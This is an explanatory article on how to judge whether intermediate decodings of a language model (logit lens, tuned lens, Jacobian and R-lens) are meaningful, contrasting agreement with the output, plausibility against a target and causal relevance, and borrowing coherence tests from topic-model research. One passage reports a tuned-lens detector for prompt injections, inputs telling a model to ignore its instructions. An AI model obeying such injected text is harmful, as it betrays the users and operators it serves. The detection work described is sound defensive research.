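# Measuring whether a language model's intermediate decodings are meaningful

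## What an intermediate decoding is, and three questions to ask of it

A large language model predicts the next piece of text through a stack of layers, which pass long lists of numbers from one to the next. An intermediate decoding turns one of these lists, taken from partway up the stack, into a ranking of items from the model's vocabulary, with the best match first. Researchers read these rankings hoping to see intermediate results that the model computes but never writes. They usually score a decoding by how well it matches the model's final prediction, but an uninformative decoding can score well, and one that shows exactly what they were looking for can score badly.

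### From tokens to a prediction

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The word "Colosseum" takes four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a browser tool that teaches these methods to non-experts.

Each input token starts out as a vector, an ordered list of numbers (1,600 of them in the largest GPT-2). This is the first value of the residual stream, the vector that a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, keeps at each token position and updates at every layer. An attention module adds information from other positions, never later ones, and a multilayer perceptron, a small network that works on one position at a time, adds the result of its own computation. Since every update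 is an addition, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, can write the state after layer ℓ as a running sum:

h_ℓ = h_0 + (everything that layers 1 to ℓ have added)

After the last layer, the model rescales (normalizes) the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, W_U, a fixed table with one row per vocabulary token. The multiplication gives every token a score. The softmax function converts the scores to probabilities by raising *e* to each score and dividing each result by their sum, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become about 67, 24 and 9 percent. The model does this at every position in the input.

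### The logit lens

In 2020 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist tried the last step early. The post *interpreting GPT* takes the residual stream of GPT-2 at layers in the middle of its stack of 48 and sends it straight to the unembedding matrix, as if the remaining layers did not exist. With the model's own normalization included, the logit lens is

p_ℓ = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

and it requires no training. More generally, a lens is any procedure that maps a hidden state (the residual stream at some intermediate layer) to scores over tokens or phrases, and a readout is the ranked list it returns for one layer and one position. The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens, both later inventions, transform the hidden state before the unembedding step.

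It isn't obvious that the logit lens should work. As nostalgebraist pointed out, a model could perform the same computation as GPT-2 while rotating the vector arbitrarily at each layer, which would preserve all the information but make the logit lens return gibberish. The post tentatively suggests that additive updates, together with a training penalty on large weights, keep successive layers in roughly the same coordinates. Because the match is only rough, an unintelligible readout may mean that the state holds nothing one could put into words, or only that the lens has the wrong coordinates. The Alignment Forum post *r lens making j lens more faithful on early layers*, which presents a modified Jacobian lens called the R-lens, gives an example of wrong coordinates. On the token "Verona", the R-lens ranks "Italy" first at around layer 5, while the ordinary Jacobian lens puts it below rank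 1,000.

### Mars, red and a scrap of letters

The same post uses the prompt "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is", which has the answer "red". To get there by reasoning, a model has to work out that the planet is Mars. Mars is an intermediate concept, meaning one that the reasoning uses but that neither the prompt nor the answer names.

Suppose a lens gives three readouts at the final "is", from an early, a middle and a late layer. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the vocabulary has only three tokens, "red", "Mars" and "euw". The R-lens post lists "euw" among the "trash tokens" from early layers of the Jacobian lens. The probabilities are invented.

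| | "red" | "Mars" | "euw" | KL divergence from the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's output | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Late readout | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Middle readout | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 1.80 |
| Early readout | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 1.80 |

KL divergence, in the last column, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when the two are identical. For an output p and a readout q, it is the sum over all tokens of p × ln(p/q). For the middle readout, that is 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.10) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.80) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.10), or 1.978 − 0.139 − 0.035 = 1.804.

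The middle and early readouts both score 1.80. Both move most of the probability away from "red", and the sum is the same whether that probability goes to "Mars" or "euw", because the output gives the two tokens equal probability. But a person reading the two lists would immediately see that one names the planet and the other is nonsense.

KL divergence also depends on its direction. Swapping p and q changes the middle readout's score from 1.80 to 2.07. Prompted by a commenter, nostalgebraist therefore added a warning that KL divergence is not a distance and that it is misleading to picture the layers moving along a path toward the output.

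### Agreement, plausibility, use

Next-token agreement is how closely a readout matches the model's final next-token distribution. The late readout matches it closely. Semantic plausibility is how closely the tokens in a readout are related in meaning to a stated target. The middle readout is plausible if the target is the planet. Causal relevance is whether changing the direction that the lens assigns to a token changes the model's output. In the logit lens, the direction for "Mars" is essentially its row in the unembedding matrix. The readout alone can't show whether the model relies on that direction. Testing this requires altering the hidden state and running the rest of the model.

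Gurnee and colleagues (2026), who introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, did this with the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" at intermediate layers. When they swapped the hidden state's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions and left everything else unchanged, the model's top output changed from 8 to 6. For the planet prompt, one would replace Mars with Neptune and check whether the output changes from "red" to "blue".

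Another option is to delete a direction. On 30 two-step factual questions like the Mars one, the R-lens post removed the intermediate's direction from the hidden states at the second-to-last token and measured how much accuracy fell over eight samples per prompt. On nearly all the models, accuracy fell much more after removing the R-lens direction than after removing the Jacobian-lens or logit-lens direction for the same word. So two lenses can both print "Mars" even though the model depends much more on one lens's direction than on the other's.

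Activation patching, which *PatchLens* offers alongside the logit lens, is a coarser test because it transplants a whole hidden state from one prompt to another. In Lincroft and colleagues' example, the layer-20 state at "Tower", from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, decodes to "France" first and "Paris" third. Copying that state into a prompt about the Colosseum changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris". The state clearly affects the answer there, but the transplant doesn't show which direction within the state caused the change, and the top decoded token, "France", was not the model's answer.

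The three properties can occur in any combination. A middle readout of "Mars" is plausible but doesn't agree with the output. One position earlier, at "Sun", the likely next token is "is", so a readout of "is" agrees with the output but isn't plausible, because it has nothing to do with planets or colors. This second case is common. *Contrastive Projection* (2026), which compares readouts from pairs of prompts, starts from the observation that the logit lens at a position mostly shows that position's own next-token prediction.

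Agreement doesn't guarantee use either. "Red" might appear at some layer while later layers derive the color again from "Mars". Deleting the "red" direction would then not change the answer. Conversely, the "spider" direction affects an answer that it does not match. And a direction that a lens labels "euw" could overlap with one the model needs, since a lens can only use vocabulary tokens as labels.

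A decoding is most likely to mislead when it is plausible but the model doesn't use it, and Gurnee and colleagues found a clear example. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 four kinds of task on passages in a language that the text never named, such as Spanish. The word "Spanish" appeared in the readouts at comparable rates in all four, so a plausibility score would have rated them about the same. Replacing its direction with the one for "French" changed the model's answer when the task was to name the language or to name an author who wrote in it (García Márquez became Victor Hugo). But the model still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage, and its answer didn't change when the task was to spot a switch of language partway through.

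### Related to what?

Agreement is measured against the model's output, since there is one at each position. Plausibility has no standard until someone chooses a target. If the target for the planet prompt is the final answer, "crimson" counts as plausible and "Mars" is doubtful. If the target is the intermediate concept, the reverse is true. If it is a topic such as astronomy, "Jupiter" also counts, even though it is the wrong planet. For models that take images as input, the target can also be the content of an image region, such as a reddish disc, even where there is no next word to predict.

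Intermediate concepts vary in kind. The R-lens post's test items include "fame" for a passage about a woman whom strangers photograph at the grocery store, "restaurant" for a sentence that misspells the word, and "dog" for the first line of a couplet that ends in "fog".

Whether a decoding counts as correct can depend entirely on what it is compared with. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting that hung crookedly on a wall. Partway through "crookedly", the top token across a range of layers was "orange". That decoding is unrelated to the sentence and wrong as a prediction of the next token, "edly", but it fits the instruction to concentrate on citrus fruits.

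After naming the target, a scorer still has to decide which tokens count as hits. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), a method for explaining lens scores through groups of related tokens, starts from the fact that near-synonyms and translations have separate rows in the unembedding matrix. A scorer who accepts only "Mars" will therefore miss "Martian" and the Chinese word for the planet. The scorer also has to judge which word fragments are meaningful. In the readouts of *Contrastive Projection*, "loc" and "lat" are pieces of location words, while "predec" and "obe" are noise.

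### Counting hits

Much of the scoring uses ranks instead of full distributions. One can measure agreement by checking whether the model's final top token is already among a layer's top k tokens. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) does this with k = 3 for models that take speech as input. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the hit rate reaches 40 percent in the middle layers and approaches 100 percent toward the last layer.

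When the target is something other than the output, the usual score is pass@k, the share of test items whose target appears among the top k tokens of the readout. If five prompts have targets at ranks 1, 4, 9, 60 and 3,000, pass@1 is 20 percent, pass@10 is 60 percent and pass@100 is 80 percent. The formula is the same as for top-k agreement, so you need to know the target to know which property the number measures. Pass@k also ignores everything else in the list. A readout with "Mars" in tenth place, after nine meaningless letter fragments, gets the same pass@10 as one with "Mars" in first place, followed by the names of other planets.

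A given k can look generous or strict, depending on the comparison. *Silent Dissent* (2026), which looks for an AI agent's original premise after the agent has yielded to a majority, uses k = 100. That is a long list for a person to read, but it is only 0.04 to 0.08 percent of the vocabularies involved, so a random ranking would almost never put the target on it. In a real readout, a word may rank high merely because it is common or suits the subject, so *Silent Dissent* subtracts the hit rate for a control target, a deliberately wrong entity. It also leaves out the last layer, where the readout is the model's output.

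None of these counts shows whether the model uses the decoded value. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), which applies the logit lens to transformers that run the same layers repeatedly, explains that a high score shows that the hidden state lines up with a value under the model's own readout, but not whether later computation uses that value.

### Two older words

"Faithfulness" and "plausibility" had settled meanings in the study of explanations before anyone applied them to lenses. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as how convincing an interpretation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning. They give the example of a separate text generator that learns from human-written explanations. Its explanations may persuade people, but there is no guarantee that they describe how the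 model reached its decision. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they also called the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still uses the distinction, and adds that researchers can assess faithfulness only through proxies because nobody observes the decision process directly.

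From here on, faithfulness means only next-token agreement, and plausibility means relatedness to a stated target, whether or not anyone finds the list convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg's faithfulness is closer to causal relevance but more demanding than it, because a direction can affect the output without the readout accurately describing the reasoning. Other sources use the word differently. For example, the R-lens post has "more faithful" in its title, but the claim is supported by intermediate concepts and deletion tests, not by agreement with the output.

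### Nonsense, shallow guesses, better guesses

People have judged intermediate decodings by their plausibility since the logit lens was introduced. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist described a general trend across layers from "nonsense" to "shallow guesses" of the right part of speech or register, and then to "better guesses", with some phases occasionally missing. The main example was GPT-2 run on part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After "GPT-3, an", the early guesses included "enormous" and "massive". After "an aut", the guess was first "oreceptor" and later the correct "oregressive". After "175", an intermediate guess was "million", while the text has "billion" and the model's final prediction was a comma.

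The post calls such guesses "generally wrong but often sensible enough in some way", and each is sensible in a different way. "Enormous" fits the grammar and happens to be true of GPT-3. "Oreceptor" completes a real word from the wrong field. "Million" is the right kind of word after a number, and arguably a better reading of the passage than the comma that replaced it, even though the comma would have scored highest on agreement. The post measures agreement with plots of rank and KL divergence across layers, but its assessment of sensibleness rests on one reader's judgment, with no stated target and no control.

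## The tuned lens: what is gained by matching the output

After producing the logit lens readouts, nostalgebraist plotted how well they agreed with the model's output. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) instead trained a correction for each layer to bring the readout as close as possible to the model's final prediction. They then judged the corrected lens largely by how close it came. The tuned lens fixed faults in the logit lens, and papers from 2026 still use it to read early layers. But a lens can partly match the final prediction by learning which tokens are common, without using any information from the hidden state.

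### Two corrections to the logit lens

The logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 but badly on several later models. In 2021 nostalgebraist found that it extracted little from GPT-Neo, a family of open models from EleutherAI. Belrose and colleagues had similar trouble with BLOOM and OPT 125M, where the top token in more than half the layers is often the input token.

One can see what goes wrong by writing the final prediction in terms of an intermediate state:

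p_final = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ + everything the later layers add))

The logit lens sets the second part of the sum to zero. If the later layers add much the same large vector to every state, zero is a poor stand-in for it, and a fixed vector b_ℓ, learned for that layer, does better. The other correction concerns coordinates. The directions in which hidden states vary most drift from layer to layer, and a few dimensions can have enormous variance in some layers and not in others. So Belrose and colleagues also learn a matrix A_ℓ, which re-expresses the state in the final layer's coordinates. The tuned lens is then

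q_ℓ = softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

The tuned lens gives each layer its own affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) and leaves the model's W_U unchanged.

Training minimizes the average KL(p_final || q_ℓ) over ordinary text. A_ℓ starts as the identity matrix, so the tuned lens initially matches the logit lens. Training runs for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, about 66 million tokens in total.

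The tuned lens is trained to match the model's own output rather than the word that comes next in the text. Belrose and colleagues chose this target so that training wouldn't reward the lens for learning things the model hasn't learned. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) instead uses input from random processes with known next-token probabilities and trains the lens on those probabilities. It warns that such a lens may surface mechanisms the model doesn't use.

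### What improved

The tuned lens consistently had lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a distribution predicts the actual next token, than the logit lens on models of up to 20 billion parameters. *Darkness Visible* (2026) reports accuracy for a 12-layer model. After the first layer, the top token is correct 3.0 percent of the time with the logit lens and 9.0 percent with the tuned lens. The gap is widest at the seventh layer, 10.8 against 19.0 percent, and closes at the last, where both reach 39.0 percent.

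The correction works less well on models that use a single matrix both to turn tokens into vectors and to turn vectors back into scores. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026), tuned lenses had a higher KL divergence in the early layers of such models than in models with two separate matrices. GPT-Neo-2.7B uses a shared matrix, so some of what made it hard for the logit lens may remain after the tuned lens is trained.

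Belrose and colleagues also measured a lens's bias by averaging its readouts over a large amount of text, doing the same for the model's outputs, and taking the KL divergence between the two averages. For the logit lens on GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the outputs of the 160-million-parameter and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models differ by only 0.0068 bits. Such a large bias makes it hard to treat the sequence of readouts as a prediction that improves with evidence, because one could say in advance which tokens will gain probability. The tuned lens removed most of this bias.

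Belrose and colleagues also ran two tests that went beyond measuring whether the tuned lens's output agrees with the model's. In the first, they found the directions in the hidden state that most affect the lens's output, erased each one by setting the state's component along it to its average value, and ran the rest of the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, directions with larger effects on the lens's output also tended to have larger effects on the model's, with a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. In the second test, on Pythia 160M, they replaced the state's components along the ten most influential directions with those from another text and checked whether the lens's output and the model's output shifted the same way. The shifts matched somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer, and better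 in late layers than in early ones.

These tests measure causal relevance, and a lens that ignored the hidden state would have no influential directions. But they concern directions that change the whole predicted distribution, so they don't show that the model is using a representation of the planet when the tuned lens ranks "Mars" near the top.

Some uses of the tuned lens don't require the decoded tokens to be meaningful. Belrose and colleagues used it to detect prompt injections, inputs that tell a model to ignore its instructions, by checking whether the answer options' probabilities change unusually across layers. On the yes/no questions of the BoolQ dataset, one such detector separated attacked prompts from normal ones perfectly with the tuned lens, but did only a little better than chance with the logit lens. A baseline that used hidden states from a middle layer, with no lens, also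 separated them perfectly.

### A lens that ignores the hidden state

Imagine a lens that returns the same distribution q for every hidden state. Write p_x for the model's output in context x, and p̄ for the average of these outputs over all contexts. The lens's average KL divergence splits into two parts:

mean KL(p_x || q) = mean KL(p_x || p̄) + KL(p̄ || q)

The last term is zero when q equals p̄, so the best constant lens always returns the average next-token distribution. Its score is the remaining term, the mutual information between context and next token, which measures how much knowing the context reduces uncertainty about the model's next token on average. This score depends on the model and the text, and is the same for every layer.

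Take two equally common contexts and a vocabulary of two tokens, "red" and "Mars". One context is the earlier prompt about the color of the planet fourth from the Sun, and suppose the model's output is (0.9, 0.1). The other is "the planet with the color of a ripe tomato is", with output (0.1, 0.9). The average is (0.5, 0.5). In each context the constant lens scores

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37 nats

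(a nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural, equal to about 1.44 bits).

Now suppose another lens shows the intermediate concept each time. For the first prompt, the concept is "Mars" and the readout is (0.1, 0.9), so the KL divergence is 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9), or 1.76 nats. For the tomato prompt, the concept is "red" and the readout is (0.9, 0.1), which also gives 1.76 nats. You could always tell the two prompts apart from these readouts, and you would also learn how the model got to its answer. The constant lens's readouts contain no information about either prompt, yet its KL divergence is just over a fifth as large.

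The constant lens gets a perfect score of zero bits on the bias measure because its average readout is the average output. The logit lens's bias of 4 to 5 bits is a real fault, but a lens can avoid this bias without decoding anything.

The tuned lens could become a constant lens if training set A_ℓ to zero and chose a b_ℓ that W_U turns into roughly the average distribution. Such a vector seems to exist. In *The Direction of Ignorance*, Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) fitted a single direction that W_U converts into a close approximation of token frequencies in a large text corpus. They found one in every model family they examined (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia), at sizes from 0.4 to 405 billion parameters. This means a learned bias can easily favor common tokens, but they studied the state after the last layer, so the result doesn't show what tuned lenses learn at intermediate layers.

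A tuned lens's KL divergence needs to be compared with a baseline, the constant lens's KL divergence on the same text. Only the improvement over that baseline is evidence that the lens has read something from the state. One way to estimate the baseline is to train a second lens on outputs from other contexts, since the best it can learn is the average output. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* includes similar controls, with lenses trained on shuffled and random targets.

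### The bias term in Claude Sonnet 4.5

A real tuned lens relies on something close to this. Gurnee and colleagues compared the logit lens and the tuned lens at each layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In roughly the first third of the model, the two lenses assign very similar directions to the same token, with a cosine similarity of around 0.9 (1 would mean identical directions). This comparison involves only A_ℓ, so A_ℓ must be close to the identity. The lenses' readouts still differ greatly, but when Gurnee and colleagues removed b_ℓ, the KL divergence between them fell to nearly zero. So the tuned lens's better agreement with the output in those layers comes almost entirely from b_ℓ, which is the same for every input.

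They conclude that the tuned lens is "ignoring the input" there, which slightly overstates the case for the readouts. With A_ℓ close to the identity, the lens decodes h_ℓ + b_ℓ, which still contains the hidden state, so the readout can change from one position to the next. The improvement over the logit lens comes from b_ℓ, which does not depend on the input.

The vector b_ℓ is derived as a stand-in for what the later layers add on average. If it puts "the" at the top of an early readout, "the" reflects that average contribution rather than something the model has already computed by that layer.

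In later layers, the tuned lens's output does depend on the input, but it tends to show the eventual answer and skip the intermediate concepts. Barez and colleagues describe this as a limit of the method, which they say is designed to show what the model will probably predict, not what it is computing.

### Are frequent tokens the model's first guesses?

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) interpret the early layers very differently. They ran the tuned lens on GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B, using Wikipedia passages cut off at random points, and recorded how common each layer's top token is in Wikipedia. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top token is one of the ten most frequent tokens more than 75 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for the model's final predictions. About 80 percent of those frequent first-layer tokens differ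 from the model's final prediction.

Gupta and colleagues propose that early layers have gathered little context, so the model begins with a statistical guess and refines it later. With no context, "the" would be a sensible guess for the next word.

The logit lens shows nearly the opposite on the same models, with early top tokens that come mostly from outside the thousand most frequent. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens's inability to decode early layers, which is reasonable given its record. Still, the frequent tokens are then visible only through a lens trained to match the output, and the team ran several checks on whether the training had produced them.

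"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" reports that, at a given layer, the average probability the tuned lens gives each vocabulary token matches the token's average probability at the final layer. The logit lens gives frequent tokens far too little probability. The paper concludes that the tuned lens doesn't inflate common tokens. But the constant lens would pass this check perfectly, for the same reason that it has zero bias, so the result doesn't show whether the tuned lens decodes a first guess or a learned average.

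They next argue that a training artifact should appear in all layers, because each layer's lens is trained with the same loss, but frequent tokens dominate only in the early ones. This counts against a loss that overrates common tokens everywhere, but not against a lens that falls back on the average when it can get little from the state. Such a lens would also show common tokens in early layers and more specific ones later, as the states become easier to decode.

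In the last and most direct check, Gupta and colleagues retrained the Pythia-6.9B lens with the contribution of "the" to the loss cut by a factor of 1,000, so that it counted about as much as a token ranked between 101st and 1,000th in frequency. "The" remained the second most common top token in the early layers. If its prominence had depended on how often it appears in the loss, it should have dropped well down the ranking.

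That is decent evidence against the simplest kind of artifact. However, the other frequent tokens kept their full weight, which could matter given Liu and colleagues' result. If common tokens lie along a shared direction, a b_ℓ that raises "of", "and" and the comma will tend to raise "the" too, even if "the" has little weight. Reducing the weight of all the common tokens at once would be a harder test.

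The two findings are compatible as observations. They come from different models, and a constant push toward common tokens would produce the pattern that Gupta and colleagues saw, in which frequent tokens rank highest in early layers, are mostly replaced in later ones, and are missing from the logit lens output. The disagreement is about whether the early guess comes from the model or from the lens.

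Some evidence suggests that the early readouts reflect the model. Liu and colleagues found that a model's final prediction moves toward corpus frequencies when the context is vague or scrambled, so models do fall back on those frequencies, at least at the output. The early readouts also vary. In Pythia, "the" is only the second most common top token, so at least one other token sometimes ranks first. A lens that always printed "the" would be right about 4 to 5 percent of the time, based on the word's frequency in Wikipedia as reported by Gupta and colleagues. *Darkness Visible* reports that the 12-layer model's tuned lens is right 3.5 percent of the time before any layer has run, which is no better, but 9.0 percent after the first layer. The comparison is rough because the texts differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the lens is using information from the model by then.

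The evidence supports the claim that an affine map can get little more than base rates out of the earliest layers. Before calling the frequent tokens the model's guesses, we would want evidence that they still appear without the bias b_ℓ, or that later layers use them. Removing the bias from the Pythia lens, as Gurnee and colleagues did for Sonnet 4.5, would answer much of the question.

Gupta and colleagues also found that when the model's final prediction is a determiner such as "the", that word first becomes the readout's top prediction at around layer 5 on average, compared with about layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. They infer that easy words need less computation. But a lens that favors "the" would produce some of this difference by itself, because "the" would already rank first in the earliest layers whenever the model ends up predicting it.

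Their evidence about the middle layers is stronger, because part of it doesn't involve a lens. In one experiment they copied a hidden state from a sentiment question, with the options "positive" and "negative", into a multiple-choice question with the options A to D. The model still answered with a letter when the state was copied at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it was copied at a later one. On three of the four models, this change occurred near the layer where the tuned lens first showed all the permitted options, and nothing else, at the top of its list. Llama3-8B was the exception, because its sentiment readouts also included "neutral", which wasn't an option. In this experiment, at least, the tokens in the readout give some information about what the model is about to do.

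### When the score rises and the reading doesn't

Belrose and colleagues encountered a version of the same problem in an appendix. They used both lenses to decode directions taken from the weights of a small Pythia model, then used a separate word-similarity model to score how similar the top tokens in each list were to one another. For one set of directions from the attention modules, the average score rose from 0.116 with the logit lens to 0.167 with the tuned lens. But the score also rose for random matrices made by shuffling the weights, from 0.070 to 0.116, which is about what the real weights scored with the logit lens.

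The margin over random barely increased, from 0.047 to 0.051. Belrose and colleagues warn that leaving out the random matrices would "imply a far greater improvement than actual". In their table, the margin is larger with the tuned lens in five of the eight comparisons and smaller in three, although they state that it is consistently larger. A likely reason for the high random scores is that a lens trained to imitate the output pulls almost any vector toward the same group of common tokens, which resemble one another.

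Results on actual hidden states are mixed too. *LatentLens* (2026) decodes the parts of an image that a language model receives as input. The share of interpretable readouts was 1.8 percentage points higher with the tuned lens than with the logit lens for one pair of models, and lower for the other three pairs.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports a case where better decoding scores led to worse choices of which layer to steer. Steering means adding a vector to the hidden state to push the model toward a chosen answer, and it works much better at some layers than at others. For Gemma-2-2B, the paper compares the best layer for steering, found by trying all 26, with the layer where each lens scores highest. The tuned lens raised the scores in the middle layers, for example from 0.260 to 0.698 at layer 22 on geography questions. Yet the logit lens's highest-scoring layer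 was the best one, or nearly as good, for four of the five kinds of task, while the tuned lens's was for only one. On analogies, the logit lens scored highest at layer 24, which was the best layer, and the tuned lens at layer 21, where steering had 8 percent as much effect. The tuned lens's trained map could predict the answer from layer 21, but the model's remaining layers made little use of a vector added there.

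## Topic models and word vectors: human and automatic tests of relatedness

More than a decade before the logit lens, researchers working on topic models had to ask whether a list of top words means anything. A topic model sorts a collection of documents into themes without using labels. Each theme, or topic, is a probability distribution over words, and people interpret it by reading its most probable words and guessing what they have in common. As with lenses, researchers usually scored topic models on prediction, and they needed an experiment with human readers to find out whether better prediction meant more sensible lists.

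### Finding the intruder

*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced a test called word intrusion. A participant sees six words in random order and tries to pick out the intruder. Five are the most probable words of one topic. The intruder is improbable in that topic but probable in another, so that participants can't identify it just because it is a rare word. It is easy to find when the other five belong together, like "apple" among "dog", "cat", "horse", "pig" and "cow". If the five seem unrelated, participants have to guess, with a one in six chance of being right. The score, called model precision, is the share of participants who pick the intruder.

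Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of topic model, all of which treat a document as a mixture of topics. Probabilistic latent semantic indexing (pLSI) fits each document's mixture separately. Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) assumes the mixtures come from a common distribution, and the correlated topic model (CTM) also allows for topics that tend to occur together. They fitted each kind with 50, 100 and 150 topics to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and to 10,000 Wikipedia articles. They kept back a fifth of the documents to measure held-out likelihood, the probability a model gives to the words of documents it hasn't seen. Eight paid online workers did each intrusion task.

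CTM generally had the best predictive scores but the worst scores on the human tests, where LDA did best in most cases. Across the fitted models, Chang and colleagues found that precision tended to fall as likelihood rose. In one LDA topic, the top words were "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", and seven of the eight workers chose "taxis" as the intruder, although the model had put it in the topic.

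The negative trend is weaker evidence than the gap between the two measures, because each corpus has only nine fitted models and the number of topics varies along with the kind of model. CTM's lead in prediction also depends on the measure, since it had the best likelihood in three of the six comparisons but the best average rank for the words that actually occurred in five. Chang and colleagues point out that the test may be unfair to CTM because the intruders can come from a topic closely correlated with the one under test. Even so, likelihood clearly couldn't replace human judgments.

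Held-out likelihood resembles next-token agreement in that both score predictions without testing whether the words make sense together. But likelihood compares a topic model with real text, whereas agreement compares a readout with the language model's own output. Topics are also part of the calculation that produces the topic model's prediction, which is an average of the topics' word probabilities weighted by each topic's share of the document. "Taxis" may seem out of place in a topic, but it still affects what the topic model predicts. A lens readout comes from a procedure outside the language model, so an odd word in it may be there only because the lens uses the wrong coordinates.

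### Three automatic scores

Human tests are slow and expensive, so researchers looked for formulas that would give similar results. Suppose a lens returns "Mars", "Venus", "Saturn", "orbit" and "banana". These five tokens form ten pairs, of which six contain only astronomy words and four include "banana". The numbers below are invented.

The first score uses pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two words occur near each other than they would by chance. Normalized PMI (NPMI) rescales it to run from −1 to 1:

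PMI(a, b) = ln( P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) )

NPMI(a, b) = PMI(a, b) / −ln P(a, b)

The probabilities come from counting words within a short window, often ten words, in a large reference corpus. Suppose each of the five words appears in one window per thousand, and any two of the four astronomy words appear together in one window per ten thousand. Each astronomy pair then has a PMI of ln(0.0001/0.000001), or 4.6, and an NPMI of 4.6/9.2, or 0.5. If "banana" appears with each of the other words only as often as expected by chance, its four pairs score 0, and the average over all ten pairs is 0.30.

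The same counts can also be used to find the intruder automatically, by summing each word's PMI with the other four and choosing the word with the lowest total. "Banana" gets 0 and each astronomy word gets 13.8.

In *Inducing Interpretability in Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2017), Chandrahas, Sengupta and colleagues used PMI as a training goal as well as a score. Their system represents people, places and things as vectors so that it can predict missing facts. They added a training term that rewards similar vectors for entities with high PMI, then asked people to find an intruder placed among the top five entities on each of 25 dimensions. Without the extra term, the majority of three annotators found the intruder on 12 percent of dimensions, slightly below the 17 percent expected from guessing. With it, they found the intruder on 84 percent. The standard score for predicting missing facts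 fell only slightly, from 31.6 to 30.4.

The second score is the average cosine similarity between the tokens' vectors:

mean cosine = (sum of cos(w_a, w_b) over all pairs) / (number of pairs)

Here w_a is the vector that an embedding model assigns to token a. If each pair of astronomy words has a cosine of 0.6 and each pair with "banana" has a cosine of 0.1, the list scores (6 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.1)/10, or 0.40. The score depends heavily on the embedding model.

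The third kind of score checks the list against categories that people have written down. Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2017), in *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, assembled SEMCAT, a set of 6,559 words in 110 categories such as metals, cooking and geography, starting from word lists made for education. For a category with n words, their score is

score = 100 × (category words among the top λn words) / n

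where λ sets how far down the ranking to look. The list gets the score of its best category. With λ = 1 and a toy astronomy category of "Mars", "Venus", "Saturn", "orbit" and "comet", the five-token list contains four of the five words and scores 80. A toy fruit category that includes "banana" would give 20, so the result is 80.

This formula measures what fraction of the category's words appear in the list. Şenel and colleagues applied it to rankings of 50,000 words, where one can look as far down as necessary. SEMCAT categories average 91 words, so a top-20 readout could cover only 22 percent of an average-sized category, even if every word in the readout belonged to it. For short readouts, it makes more sense to divide by the length of the list, which gives the fraction of the list that belongs to the category.

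Taking the best of 110 categories also gives almost any list of words some chance of a match. Şenel and colleagues therefore scored random vectors too, and found that ordinary word vectors from GloVe, a widely used method, did little better. Both scores rose with the number of categories. No set of categories can include every grouping a person might recognize, such as their examples of things that share a color ("sun", "lemon" and "honey") or are slow ("snail", "tractor" and "tortoise").

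### Coherent but irrelevant

All three scores measure coherence, which is how closely the items in a list are related to one another. They do not measure plausibility, which can only be judged against a target. For example, a list of fruit names is coherent but irrelevant to a question about planets.

Comparing each token with the target, instead of with the other tokens, turns the cosine score into a measure of relatedness. For example, the target could be "planet" for the prompt about the color of the planet fourth from the Sun. The invented values are the same as before, 0.6 for two words on the same subject and 0.1 for two words on different subjects.

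| Readout | Coherence | Relatedness to "planet" |
|---|---|---|
| Mars, Venus, Saturn, orbit, banana | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| apple, pear, plum, cherry, banana | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Mars, Venus, red, crimson, scarlet | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The fruit list is the most coherent and the least relevant. The last list has the lowest coherence but is arguably the most informative, because it includes both the intermediate concept and the answer. A hidden state that carries two ideas at once tends to produce a mixed list, and the mixture lowers the coherence score.

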